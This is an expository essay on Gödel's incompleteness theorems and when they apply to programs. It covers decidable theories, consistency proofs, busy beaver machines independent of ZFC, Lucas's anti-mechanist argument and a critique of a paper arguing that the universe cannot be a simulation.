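Presburger arithmetic is PA without multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that it is complete and decidable. Its language can express that one number is larger than another, that a number is even (∃y x = y + y), and multiplication by a fixed number, such as 3x, written x + x + x. But a formula with one free variable can define only sets that eventually repeat at regular intervals, like the even numbers. The gaps between the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, ... keep growing, so no formula defines the set of squares, and it follows that none defines multiplication. The theory can be complete because many hard questions about numbers, including most questions about primes, cannot be stated in its language. Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930 that the theory of multiplication without addition is also complete.

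Tarski's theory of the real numbers is a more surprising case, because it has both addition and multiplication. Its variables range over the real numbers, and its language also has a symbol for order. Tarski showed that every formula in this language is equivalent to one without quantifiers. For example, "there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c. A sentence without quantifiers is about particular numbers, as in 9 ≥ 8, so a program can check it. The theory is therefore complete and decidable, and Tarski showed that Euclidean geometry is too.

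This theory does not contain Q, even though the natural numbers are real numbers, because no formula in its language separates the natural numbers from the other reals. A formula with one free variable picks out a finite number of points and intervals, while the natural numbers are infinitely many separate points. By a theorem of Lagrange, "x is the sum of four squares" picks out exactly the natural numbers when the variables range over the integers, but over the reals it picks out every number from 0 upwards. The natural numbers are also definable among the fractions, as Cheng notes, so the true sentences about the integers and those about the fractions are both undecidable.

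Adding a symbol for the sine function to Tarski's language would bring incompleteness back, since the integers are the solutions of sin(πx) = 0. Whether a theory contains arithmetic depends on what its language can define and what its axioms prove, not just on whether the natural numbers are among the things it describes.

The last escape is inconsistency. Suppose we add the axiom 0 = S0 to Q. By axiom 2, the new theory also proves 0 ≠ S0. From any sentence A we can infer "A or B", where B is whatever we like, and if we also have ¬A, we can infer B. The theory therefore proves every sentence in its language. It is complete, and a program can decide its theorems by always answering "yes". (A machine that contradicts itself need not go on to assert everything, because it may not draw all these conclusions.)

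The table compares these theories with Q, PA and ZFC. A theory is "listable" if a program can list its theorems. The last row is true arithmetic, which fails the first check.

| Theory | Listable | Contains Q | Consistent | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ZFC | Yes | Yes | Assumed | No, if consistent |
| Presburger arithmetic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
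| Tarski's theory of the reals | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Q with the axiom 0 = S0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| True arithmetic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first theorem implies that no theory has "yes" in all four columns. But a theory with a "no" in one of the first three columns can still be incomplete. For example, the original system of even numbers lacks Q and is incomplete.

### How anyone knows that a system is consistent

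The simplest reason to believe that Q and PA are consistent is that their axioms are true of the natural numbers. The rules of logic lead only from truths to truths, and 0 = S0 is false, so neither system can prove it. ZFC can formalize this argument for PA, but PA can't, because the argument needs a definition of truth for all sentences of arithmetic, and Tarski proved that the language of arithmetic has no such definition. The argument is good for most purposes, but it won't persuade people who doubt PA, because they will probably doubt ZFC even more.

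Mathematicians can also show that one theory is consistent if another is. McGee traces this method to Eugenio Beltrami, who interpreted non-Euclidean geometry in Euclidean geometry in 1868. If the non-Euclidean axioms led to a contradiction, translating the proof would produce a contradiction in Euclidean geometry. In 1938 Gödel used a similar method to show that adding the axiom of choice to the other axioms of ZFC creates no contradiction if those axioms are consistent.

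The second theorem rules out some such results. If ZFC is consistent, PA cannot prove that the consistency of PA implies the consistency of ZFC. If it could, ZFC would prove the implication too, since ZFC proves everything that PA does. ZFC also proves that PA is consistent, so it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by the second theorem if ZFC is consistent.

Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent avoids set theory by using *ordinals*, which extend the order of the natural numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and, much later, ω^ω. The first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on is called ε₀. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. A step down from ω, for example, leads to some natural number n, after which at most n steps remain. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA and showed that any proof of a contradiction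 could be turned into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would give an endless descent, so no proof of a contradiction exists.

This argument is elementary except for the principle that no descent from below ε₀ goes on forever, which PA cannot prove. Gentzen needed induction over a longer order than PA does, but only for very simple statements, while PA allows induction for formulas with any number of quantifiers, so his principle isn't simply a stronger version of what PA assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such principles as acceptable even to constructivists, who reject much of set theory. Someone who doubts PA could reasonably find the proof reassuring, although it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to assume less than PA in every respect.

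Nobody has a comparable proof for ZFC. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, writes that mathematicians "(almost) universally" believe it to be consistent. They have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction, and its axiom of separation blocks Russell's paradox. Many also think its axioms correctly describe sets as built up in stages. Some stronger theories, with axioms for extremely large sets, prove ZFC consistent, but anyone who doubts ZFC has at least as much reason to doubt them.

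Long use of a formal system can reveal a contradiction but cannot prove that none exists. Fenner describes a program called FindContradiction, which searches all the proofs of a system and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever when searching its proofs, but no finite part of the run proves that it will. Results about what ZFC cannot prove therefore carry the condition "if ZFC is consistent". The same condition applies to the formal system that someone attributes to a machine, and there is usually no century of experience with that system to support it.

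### What the second theorem requires

For the second theorem, F has to prove that Con(F) implies F's Gödel sentence G. Q proves too few general laws for the usual argument, which needs some induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory between Q and PA, as roughly the minimum. A version of the theorem holds for Q, but logicians have disputed whether the sentence it shows to be unprovable expresses consistency in so weak a theory.

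The usual proof relies on three properties of the formula Prov, which Martin Löb put into their standard form in 1955. Here Prov(A) means Prov applied to the code number of A.

- If F proves A, then F proves Prov(A).
- F proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
- F proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

With these properties, the argument inside F is as follows. Suppose Prov(G). Then Prov(Prov(G)), by the last property. F proves that Prov(G) implies ¬G, so the other two properties give Prov(¬G). Since both G and ¬G are provable, so is a contradiction, and Con(F) is false. Therefore, if Con(F) is true, G is not provable, which is equivalent to G.

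The first theorem needs only a formula that correctly identifies proofs, but the second also depends on how that formula is written. Cheng reports an example from Mostowski, in which a proof is "proper" if its last line is not 0 = S0. If PA is consistent, all its proofs are proper, so "has a proper proof" applies to exactly the same sentences as "has a proof". Yet PA proves immediately that 0 = S0 has no proper proof. This notion lacks the second of Löb's properties, because PA cannot rule out that A and A → 0 = S0 both have proper proofs, even though it proves that 0 = S0 has none.

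### Feferman's odd description of the axioms

Mostowski's example changes what counts as a proof. Feferman's *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960) keeps the logic the same and changes only the description of the axioms. A description is a formula α(x) that picks out the code numbers of the axioms. Each description gives a sentence Con_α, which expresses that no contradiction follows from the sentences whose code numbers satisfy α.

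Feferman later explained in *My route to arithmetization* that he built his example by describing the "longest" consistent initial segment of PA's axioms. With the axioms arranged in a list, α*(x) means that x is an axiom on the list and that the axioms up to and including x are consistent. Since PA is consistent, all its axioms satisfy α*, so α* defines exactly the set of PA's axioms. Mostowski had shown in 1952 that PA proves the consistency of any finite number of its own axioms, so PA proves of each individual axiom that it satisfies α*.

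PA also proves Con_α*. Suppose a contradiction followed from sentences that satisfy α*. The proof would be finite, so one of its axioms would come last on the list. But that axiom satisfies α* only if all the axioms up to that point are consistent, and these include every axiom in the proof.

The second theorem still holds, because PA does not prove the general statement that *all* its axioms satisfy α*, though it proves this for each axiom individually. If PA proved the general statement, it could combine it with Con_α* to prove the usual Con(PA). So PA proves the consistency of a set of axioms that is in fact its own, but it cannot prove that the set is its own.

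Feferman also found a condition that excludes such descriptions. He called a formula an RE-formula if it has, roughly, the form "there is a calculation that shows x to be an axiom". If α is an RE-formula that picks out the axioms of a consistent extension of PA, that extension does not prove Con_α. The formula α* is not an RE-formula. To confirm directly that a sentence satisfies α*, one would have to rule out infinitely many possible proofs of a contradiction.

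A program cannot get around the second theorem by copying Feferman's description, α*. Suppose a program prints the axioms of PA in order, but before printing each one, it searches for a contradiction for a limited time and stops for good if it finds one. Since PA is consistent, the program prints every axiom. But "the program prints x" is an RE-formula, so PA does not prove that the printed axioms are consistent. α* excludes contradictions of every length, whereas each of the program's finite searches might miss a contradiction with a longer proof.

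Feferman later noticed that he had overlooked a more general result. The form of the description doesn't matter if some finite part of PA can prove, for every axiom, that it fits the description. No finite part can do this for α*, because proving that later axioms fit it takes more and more of PA's axioms. The claim "this system cannot prove its own consistency" must therefore also specify how the consistency sentence describes the system. A description based on a program that lists the axioms is a safe choice.

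### A dispute about the consistency sentence

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA), but denies that this makes the consistency of PA unprovable in PA. Con(PA) is a single sentence saying that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. Some structures that satisfy PA's axioms contain extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In those structures the sentence also covers the extra objects, which do not encode real proofs, so Artemov considers it stronger than consistency. He prefers an infinite series of sentences, "0 does not encode a proof of a contradiction", "1 does not encode a proof of a contradiction" and so on, each of which PA proves by calculation.

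Artemov describes a procedure that takes any number n and constructs a proof in PA that n does not encode a proof of 0 = S0. If n encodes a proof, the procedure finds how complex its formulas are. PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, though not for all arithmetical sentences at once. The procedure uses the appropriate definition to show that every line of the proof is true, and so that the last line isn't 0 = S0. PA proves that the procedure always works. Artemov counts this as a proof of PA's consistency within PA.

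Artemov himself points out that the formal part of this achievement is easy to obtain by a trick. Another procedure could check whether n encodes a proof of a contradiction. If it doesn't, the procedure writes out the check as a proof. If it does, the procedure uses the contradiction to prove the required sentence. PA proves that this procedure always works too, and the same trick would work in an inconsistent system. Artemov excludes the trick by requiring that the procedure come from a sound informal proof of consistency. He replies that the standard view also depends on an informal judgement that Con(PA) expresses consistency and contrived alternatives like Rosser's do not. This is fair, but it leaves the informal proof as the only reason to believe that PA is consistent.

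Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) extends the method to set theory, where the single consistency sentence is again unprovable. The method also has limits within arithmetic. Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) reports that PA cannot prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA) even in Artemov's sense, a result that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently.

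## Third check: is it the program, or a theory about the program?

A theory that passes the first two checks has a Gödel sentence it does not prove. We can draw a conclusion about a program from this only if the program is connected to the theory in the right way. People often confuse three such connections.

- A program can *list* a theory's theorems. One example is the program that prints the theorems of PA. If PA does not prove a sentence, this program never prints it.
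- A theory can *describe* a program. Its sentences are then about what the program does at each step, and the program itself may do anything, such as sort a list of names.
- A program can *simulate* a process that makes no statements. A weather model calculates the air pressure in each region an hour from now, then an hour after that. Neither the air nor the list of pressures proves anything.

Gödel's theorems limit what a program can print only when the program lists theorems. If a theory describes a program, the limits apply to the theory. The program that lists PA's theorems can have all three connections at once, since PA can also describe it and a second program can simulate it.

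### A machine with two states

A very small Turing machine shows what it means for a theory to describe a program. The machine has two *states*, or internal conditions, which we call A and B. We write 0 for a blank square and 1 for a marked one.

| State | Symbol scanned | Writes | Moves | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | halt |

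The machine starts in state A on a blank tape. It uses only four squares, and brackets mark the one that it is scanning.

| After step | State | Tape | Left number | Right number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 0 [0] 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 0 1 [0] | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0 0 [1] 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 0 [0] 1 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | A | [0] 1 1 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | B | 1 [1] 1 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | halt | 1 1 [1] 1 | 3 | 1 |

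This two-state machine halts after 6 steps and leaves 4 marks. Some others run forever, but Yedidia and Aaronson note in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) that no two-state machine that halts on a blank tape takes more than 6 steps. They write BB(k) for the most steps a k-state machine can take on a blank tape before halting, so BB(2) = 6.

The last two columns express the run as arithmetic. We read the squares on each side of the scanned square as a binary number, with the nearest square as the units digit. When the machine writes a 1 and moves left, the right number doubles and increases by 1. In the fourth step, for example, it goes from 3 to 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Moving right reverses the calculation. Since 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, the newly scanned square holds a 1 and the new right number is 3.

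Each step therefore reduces to a few sums and products of particular numbers, and Q proves all the correct ones. Gödel's method of remainders turns "this machine halts" into the statement that some pair of numbers encodes a run that starts in state A on a blank tape and ends in a halt. A proof in Q needs only the right pair and a check of each stage.

This works for every finished run. The proof for a run of a billion steps is enormous, but it is still finite and consists of calculation.

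No finished run can show that a machine never halts, so a proof needs another method. Suppose we change the last instruction so that the machine enters state A instead of halting. From step 6 on, it moves back and forth between the same two marked squares forever. PA proves this by induction, because the machine's configuration after step 6 recurs after step 8, and so after every second step from then on.

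Some machines never halt, but even induction isn't enough to prove it. A consistent formal system containing Q never proves "this machine never halts" about a machine that halts, because Q proves that it halts. No program can list exactly the machines that never halt, so every such system fails to prove some true statements of this form.

In Oberhoff's example, the system proves that a program has not halted after 1 step, after 2 steps, and so on for each number, by writing out the steps. But it does not prove the single sentence that the program never halts.

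### A machine that searches ZFC for a contradiction

Fenner's program FindContradiction is a definite example when it searches the proofs of ZFC, because it then runs forever if and only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC proved that the program runs forever, it would prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent. Showing that ZFC doesn't prove that the program *halts* takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, as it did for the negation of Gödel's sentence. A consistent theory can still prove, falsely, that a program halts at some unspecified step.

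Yedidia and Aaronson wanted to know how small such a machine could be, and built one with 7,910 states. It looks for a counterexample to a statement about certain graphs whose points are finite sets of fractions. They chose this over searching ZFC's proofs because they expected that a machine containing the axioms and the rules of logic would be huge. The logician Harvey Friedman had found that the statement about graphs can be true only if ZFC is consistent. A ZFC proof that the machine never halts would therefore again lead to a ZFC proof of ZFC's consistency. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page that tracks these machines, Friedman has not published a proof of his result.

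Searching directly for a contradiction took fewer states. Stefan O'Rear had a machine with 1,919 states in the same month, May 2016, and Andrew J. Wade had reached 432 by August 2025. The record then fell four times in eleven days in October 2026, with some help from ChatGPT and Claude. The smallest machine listed on BusyBeaverWiki has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026, and it comes with a proof in Rocq, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

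Some of these savings came from replacing ZFC's axioms with simpler ones. Wade left out the axiom of regularity, since set theory without it is consistent exactly if set theory with it is. A 230-state machine was found that October, and theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, observed that the theory behind it seems to have just one axiom schema. Whether a machine halts can therefore be tied to the consistency of ZFC even if the machine doesn't contain ZFC's usual axioms.

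In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a report of an even smaller machine, with 192 states, that searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, a different set theory. The report comes with a computer-checked proof that New Foundations is no stronger than a theory that ZFC can prove consistent. ZFC can therefore prove that this machine never halts, so the machine doesn't break the record for ZFC.

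BB(215) is an ordinary whole number, but because of the 215-state machine, ZFC cannot prove its value if ZFC is consistent. Suppose ZFC proved that BB(215) is some number b. It could then prove that the machine either halts within b steps or never halts. If ZFC is consistent, the machine is still running after b steps, and ZFC could prove that by calculation. ZFC would then prove that the machine never halts, which it cannot do.

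None of this affects how the machine runs. It has 430 instructions, two for each state, and a programmer could run it on a laptop until the memory ran out. ZFC proves a correct description of however many steps the laptop completes. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever on unlimited tape, but ZFC cannot prove that it runs forever.

### Lucas's "formal proof"

Lucas's argument against mechanism depends on a general way of turning a machine into a formal system. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), he holds that it is "of the essence of being a machine" to be a concrete instance of a formal system.

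1. A machine has a finite number of initial assumptions and a finite number of types of operation.
2. Write the initial assumptions as formulas, which serve as axioms, and the types of operation as rules of inference.
3. For every operation that the machine carries out, write formulas for the situation before and after it, and note which rule applies.
4. However long the machine runs, the record of its operations is "a formal proof".
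5. The conclusions that the machine can "produce as being true" therefore correspond to the theorems of a formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence, and the machine cannot produce it as true.

Lucas also allows for machines that make random choices, since a rule of inference only permits a step and does not require it.

The first four steps work well on the two-state machine. We can write each stage as a string of symbols, with the letter for the state placed just before the scanned square. The four instructions become rules for replacing part of a string, where x stands for either symbol.

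- A0 becomes 1B
- xA1 becomes Bx1
- xB0 becomes Ax1
- B1 becomes 1H

The initial formula is 00A00, and the record of the run has seven lines.

1. 00A00 (initial formula)
2. 001B0 (first rule)
3. 00A11 (third rule)
4. 0B011 (second rule)
5. A0111 (third rule)
6. 1B111 (first rule)
7. 11H11 (fourth rule)

(Machines that need more room also need a rule for adding a 0 at either end.) A program can check this record just as it checks a proof in ZFC, so we can reasonably call the record a proof of 11H11. But 11H11 describes a machine that has halted on the third of four marked squares, which is not a sentence of arithmetic. No string in this system is the negation of another, so the system can't contradict itself, and "complete" has no meaning for it. It has no Gödel sentence, and the fifth step fails.

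Lucas could fairly reply that he had a different machine in mind, one built "to produce theorems about arithmetic". Suppose a larger machine halts after printing 2 + 2 = 4. The last line of its record is a string giving its state, the position of the scanned square and everything on the tape, including any rough work, so the equation is only part of that line. The theorems of Lucas's system are therefore descriptions of the machine, not the arithmetical sentences that Gödel's argument requires.

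The difference is easy to see when a faulty instruction makes the machine print 2 + 2 = 5. The equation is false, but every line of the machine's record still follows from the one before by the machine's own rules and correctly describes the machine. So the record can be correct even if the printed sentences are false or contradict one another.

Lucas partly closes this gap by assumption. He says that a machine may choose at random to add the same number to both sides of an equation, but not to add different numbers to the two sides. This rule makes sense if every operation of the machine is an inference from one sentence to another. But most operations of actual machines move a symbol or change a state rather than draw an inference, and the machine would be no less mechanical if the result were a false equation.

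We could try to fix the construction by adding arithmetic to the record, so that its lines become sentences such as "after 6 steps the machine has halted", which we could prove by calculation from the axioms of Q. This gives a proper formal system with a Gödel sentence, but the system is our theory of the machine, not the machine itself. The machine may still be able to print a sentence that the theory does not prove. A machine with one instruction for each symbol can print any given sentence, including the Gödel sentence of a theory that describes it.

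For a machine that prints arithmetical sentences, there is a better method that doesn't use the record. A program can run the machine and list the sentences it prints, along with everything that follows from them by logic. By Craig's trick, the listed sentences are the theorems of a formal system. Lucas's fifth step can then start from this system, provided that printing a sentence counts as asserting it.

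### The wider sense of "formal system"

The term "formal system" also has a wider sense, which covers any collection of symbols with a starting arrangement and exact rules for changing that arrangement. People who say that every program is a formal system are often right in this sense.

The logician Emil Post studied systems of this kind in the 1920s and published his general account in 1943. A Post system has initial strings and rules for rewriting strings of a given shape. The four replacement rules for the two-state machine are an example, and we can turn any other Turing machine into rewriting rules in the same way. A Turing machine can also carry out the rules of any Post system. In this sense, Lucas's remark about the essence of machines is correct.

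Douglas Hofstadter opens *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) with a puzzle about such a system. Its strings consist of the letters M, I and U, and the starting string is MI. There are four rules:

- add U to the end of a string that ends in I
- double everything after the M
- replace III with U
- delete UU

We can go from MI to MII, then to MIIII, and then to MUI. The puzzle is whether we can ever reach MU.

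We can't derive MU, because it contains no I's and the number of I's can never become 0. That number starts at 1, and each rule leaves it unchanged, doubles it or reduces it by 3. If a number isn't divisible by 3, then neither is its double, nor the result of subtracting 3 from it. The number of I's is therefore never divisible by 3, as 0 is.

The string MU has no meaning, so it isn't a truth that the MIU system fails to prove. It is therefore not the system's Gödel sentence, even though the rules never produce it. The sentence "the rules never produce MU" is true, and once we encode the strings as numbers, PA proves it using the argument about divisibility by 3. Here PA is a theory about the MIU system, and the sentence it proves is a fact about that system.

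John Haugeland used chess as an example of a formal system in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). The starting position serves as an axiom, the legal moves are the rules, and the "theorems" are the positions that a game can reach. The rules limit which positions are reachable, so no game can give White nine pawns, but no position is the negation of another or a statement about numbers. Since there are only finitely many positions, a program could in principle list every reachable one and then stop, which no program can do with the theorems of PA.

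The formal systems that Gödel's theorems cover are a special case of systems that rewrite strings by fixed rules. If the strings of a Post system are sentences of arithmetic and the rules produce the theorems of PA, the first theorem applies, and the system never produces PA's Gödel sentence. Whether the theorem applies to a program that rewrites strings by fixed rules depends on what the strings are and which of them the rules produce.

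### The claim that the universe cannot be a simulation

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) draws a much larger conclusion by stepping from a theory to the thing it describes. It argues from the incompleteness theorems that the universe is not a computer simulation.

Faizal and colleagues start from the hope of a final theory of quantum gravity, from which physicists could derive space and time. They suppose that this theory is a consistent formal system that contains arithmetic and predicts all physical phenomena, and that its axioms are finite in number or can at least be listed by a program. Gödel's first theorem then implies that some true sentences in the theory's language are unprovable in it. They take these sentences to correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed internal states of particular black holes.

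To capture the missing truths, they add a "truth predicate" to the theory, with axioms that no program can list. They propose that nature contains something corresponding to this predicate. A simulation runs by an algorithm, so in their view it could reproduce only the part of physics that follows from the original axioms. They conclude that a simulated universe is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

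Nobody has a final theory of physics yet, but we can grant that it would be a consistent formal system containing arithmetic. It probably would contain arithmetic, though the reason given, that it must reproduce physicists' calculations, doesn't quite show this. Tarski's theory of the real numbers allows a good deal of calculation without containing Q.

The step from Gödel sentences to black holes is harder to accept. Faizal and colleagues define the true sentences of their theory as those that hold in the natural numbers, but a sentence about a black hole is not about the natural numbers. Gödel's theorem shows that some sentence of arithmetic is unprovable, which is no reason to think that any fact about a particular black hole is unprovable.

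They also rely on a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. They take the theorem to show that every sufficiently complex sentence is undecidable in the theory. This can't be right, because if n is a number with a trillion random digits, the sentence "n = n" is extremely complex but has a one-line proof. Chaitin's theorem is about sentences that *state* that some string is very complex, and a consistent formal system can prove only finitely many of these.

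Even if the final theory left some physical facts unprovable, it would not follow that a program couldn't simulate the physics. Suppose a universe contains only the 215-state machine and its tape, and its final theory is ZFC. A program can list ZFC's axioms, ZFC contains arithmetic, and we are assuming that it is consistent. ZFC also proves the correct state of this universe after any given number of steps. Yet it does not prove that the machine never halts, which is a true fact about this universe.

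To simulate this universe, a program only has to follow 430 instructions. The simulated machine goes through exactly the same stages as the original, so it never halts either. The programmer doesn't need to know that it never halts, or put that fact into the program. By the reasoning of Faizal and colleagues, a simulation would have to leave that fact out. But a simulation has to calculate what happens next, and it doesn't have to prove everything that is true of the whole process.

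The undecidable problems in physics that Faizal and colleagues list don't close this gap. One concerns the *spectral gap*, which is roughly the smallest amount of energy that can lift a material out of its lowest energy state. No algorithm can decide, for every possible material, whether the spectral gap stays above zero as the sample grows without limit. As they note, the proof builds the halting problem into the material. Another problem is whether a system of many particles eventually settles into thermal equilibrium. Like the question of whether a machine ever halts, both problems concern what happens when size or time has no limit. A program that can't solve them in general can still calculate how each particular sample behaves from one moment to the next.

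A different kind of discovery would support their conclusion. Suppose the laws of physics allowed a device that took the text of any program and lit a green lamp if the program halts and a red one if it doesn't. No program could simulate that device for every input, because doing so would solve the halting problem. The device's behaviour would rule out a simulation whatever theory physicists used to describe it. Faizal and colleagues give no example of such a process. Observation alone could hardly show that one exists, since a program can store and reproduce any finite list of results.

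Instead they assume that the universe comes from a theory with a truth predicate that no algorithm can capture. This assumption already contains the conclusion that no algorithm can fully reproduce the universe. Gödel's theorems don't support the assumption, because they apply equally to theories of processes that we simulate without difficulty.

Kiefer (2023), in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*, argues for the more modest conclusion that physicists can never decide whether a given theory is the final one unless space and time are made of discrete units. This limit would apply to what physicists can establish about their theories, and it could hold in a simulated universe as well as in a real one.

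## Fourth check: what does the program assert?

A program that prints sentences of arithmetic is a better candidate for a formal system than one that sorts names. In a 1964 postscript to his Princeton lectures, Gödel gave the strongest version of this view by counting "any mechanical procedure for producing formulas" as a formal system. He added that for every such procedure there is a formal system in the usual sense, with axioms and rules, that proves the same formulas, and vice versa. On this view, a program that prints formulas is a formal system and needs no further check.

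### From system to program and back

Feferman shows how to convert between systems and programs. To turn a system into a program, we use the program that lists the system's theorems, as in the first check. Turning a program into a system takes three steps.

1. Choose a formal language L.
2. Run the program and discard every output that is not a sentence of L.
3. Add everything that follows by logic from the sentences that remain.

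The result is a formal system by Craig's trick, because a second program can list it. The second program alternates between running the original program a little further and searching for short proofs from the sentences printed so far.

If we turn PA into a program and convert the program back into a system, we get the theorems of PA again, because step 3 adds nothing. But if a program prints only 2 + 2 = 4 and halts, the corresponding system has infinitely many theorems that the program never prints, such as "2 + 2 = 4 or 2 + 2 = 5".

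This conversion works on every program, so being able to convert a program is less informative than it seems. A program that prints the digits of π prints no sentences of arithmetic, so step 2 discards everything and step 3 leaves only the truths of logic. These form a formal system, but it does not contain Q and has nothing to do with π.

Gaifman (2000), in *What Godel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, accepts the conversion for theorem provers, which are programs that print sentences they have proved, but objects to extending it to all Turing machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had written about the Gödel sentence of the universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. Gaifman replies that this makes no sense, because the universal machine prints the theorems of PA when given one program and sorts names when given another. In the same way, a laptop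 has no Gödel sentence, though a program running on it may have one. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, notes a similar ambiguity in the word "machine", which can mean the hardware or the hardware with a particular program.

Even for a particular program, the conversion depends on choices that the program does not make.

### Which language?

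If a program prints strings like "2 + 2 = 4", it is natural to read them as sentences in the language of arithmetic. If it prints only numbers, the output can be interpreted in more ways. Raatikainen (2020) points out in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that a Turing machine does not correspond to any specific theory, because different codings of sentences as numbers turn the same output into different theories.

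A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on can be read as listing exactly the theorems of Presburger arithmetic. That theory is decidable, so we can assign the even numbers to its theorems and the odd numbers to all the other sentences in its language. Tarski's theory of the real numbers is also decidable, so under another coding the same program lists the theorems of that theory. The program only counts in twos, and all the work of identifying theorems goes into the coding, so anyone who wanted to read the output would have to do that work first.

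The problem also arises for undecidable theories. According to Raatikainen, some computable relabelling of sentences turns the theorems of Q into exactly the theorems of ZFC, provided that ZFC is consistent. A list of code numbers therefore doesn't settle whether a program's output is about basic arithmetic or infinite sets. The sensible rule is to read the output in the notation that the program's designers and users use.

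Raatikainen adds that many machines do not correspond to any theory under any coding. A machine that prints only the number 5 is an example, since every theory has infinitely many theorems. This doesn't contradict Feferman's result, because his conversion adds the consequences of what the machine prints, while Raatikainen asks whether the printed set is already a theory.

A language can also be too narrow. Feferman complains that logicians fix the language of a formal system once and for all, whereas mathematicians keep introducing new concepts. PA has an induction axiom for every formula in its own language, but people who accept induction usually accept it for any property, including those nobody has defined yet. Suppose we add a predicate for "true sentence of arithmetic", with suitable axioms, and allow induction for formulas that contain it. We can then prove that every theorem of PA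 is true, and therefore that PA is consistent. If a program prints the induction axioms of PA, we have to decide whether it asserts only those axioms or the general principle behind them, because only the general principle supports this proof of Con(PA).

Consistency sentences and Gödel sentences both have the form "every number has such-and-such a property", where a program can check whether any given number has the property. The language of arithmetic can express all sentences of this kind, so a limit on what a program asserts in that language is enough for arguments based on Gödel's theorems.

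### Which outputs are assertions?

Many of the sentences that programs print are not assertions. A program that looks for a proof by contradiction may print "7 = 1" as a supposition. Another may print "91 is prime" as a true-or-false question. A third may print every sentence of arithmetic to test a printer. If everything printed counted as an assertion, the third program would assert every sentence and its negation.

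Lucas avoids such cases by speaking of what a machine can produce "as being true", but he doesn't explain what marks an output as true. Designers can supply a mark, for instance by having the program write "Theorem" in front of certain lines. They may need more than one mark, because people accept sentences on different grounds. Avron gives the example of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. He wrote in 2020 that most computer scientists felt they knew it to be true, although none of them could prove it.

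Benacerraf (1967) uses this distinction against Lucas in *God, the Devil, and Godel*. He imagines a consistent theorem-proving machine called Maud whose Gödel sentence is H. Maud can prove "if Maud is consistent, then H", but cannot prove H. Benacerraf sees nothing in Gödel's theorems to stop Maud from accepting H on informal grounds, as long as this doesn't count as a proof. Suppose such a machine keeps one list of what it proves and another of what it accepts informally, including H. The machine asserts H only if we count both lists as its assertions. We then have to look for the Gödel sentence of a stronger system, provided the two lists together are consistent.

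A program must be able to apply the rule that picks out the assertions. If we count only the true sentences in the printer test, the assertions make up true arithmetic, which no program can list, even though the printer test is a very simple program. A rule such as "ignore obvious slips" causes similar trouble unless someone makes it exact. Feferman's rule, which keeps every sentence of L, is easy for a program to apply, but it also keeps every supposition and slip.

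### Does the program assert what follows?

A program may print A and "if A then B" without ever printing B. Benacerraf makes the same point about himself. He separates the sentences he can prove from everything that follows from them, and calls it "gratuitous" to assume the two sets are the same. He also thinks the assumption is false, since some deductions would be too long or complicated for him to follow.

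There are still good reasons to include the consequences. If a program prints that a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and that a lorry weighs 9, a driver will conclude that the bridge can carry the lorry, and will rightly blame the program if the bridge collapses. Including the consequences is also the cautious choice for proving a limit. The closure contains everything the program asserts and usually much more, so the program never asserts a sentence that is missing from the closure.

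This caution is useless if the closure is inconsistent, because an inconsistent closure contains every sentence. Including more consequences makes us more likely to include a contradiction that the program itself would never reach.

The same problem arises when several programs work together. Dennett suggested that a person might be several Turing machines running in parallel, so that one machine could prove the Gödel sentence of another. Gaifman answers that the parts form one large program. Their total output is recursively enumerable if each part follows an algorithm, and the same goes for a community of mathematicians who exchange proofs, if each of them follows an algorithm. This is correct, but the combined output needn't be consistent even if each part's output is. If PA proves no false sentences, then PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and by the second theorem so is PA + ¬Con(PA). But a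 program that lists the theorems of both systems prints Con(PA) and its negation. So we also have to decide whether to draw consequences from each part's assertions separately or from all of them together.

### How much time and memory?

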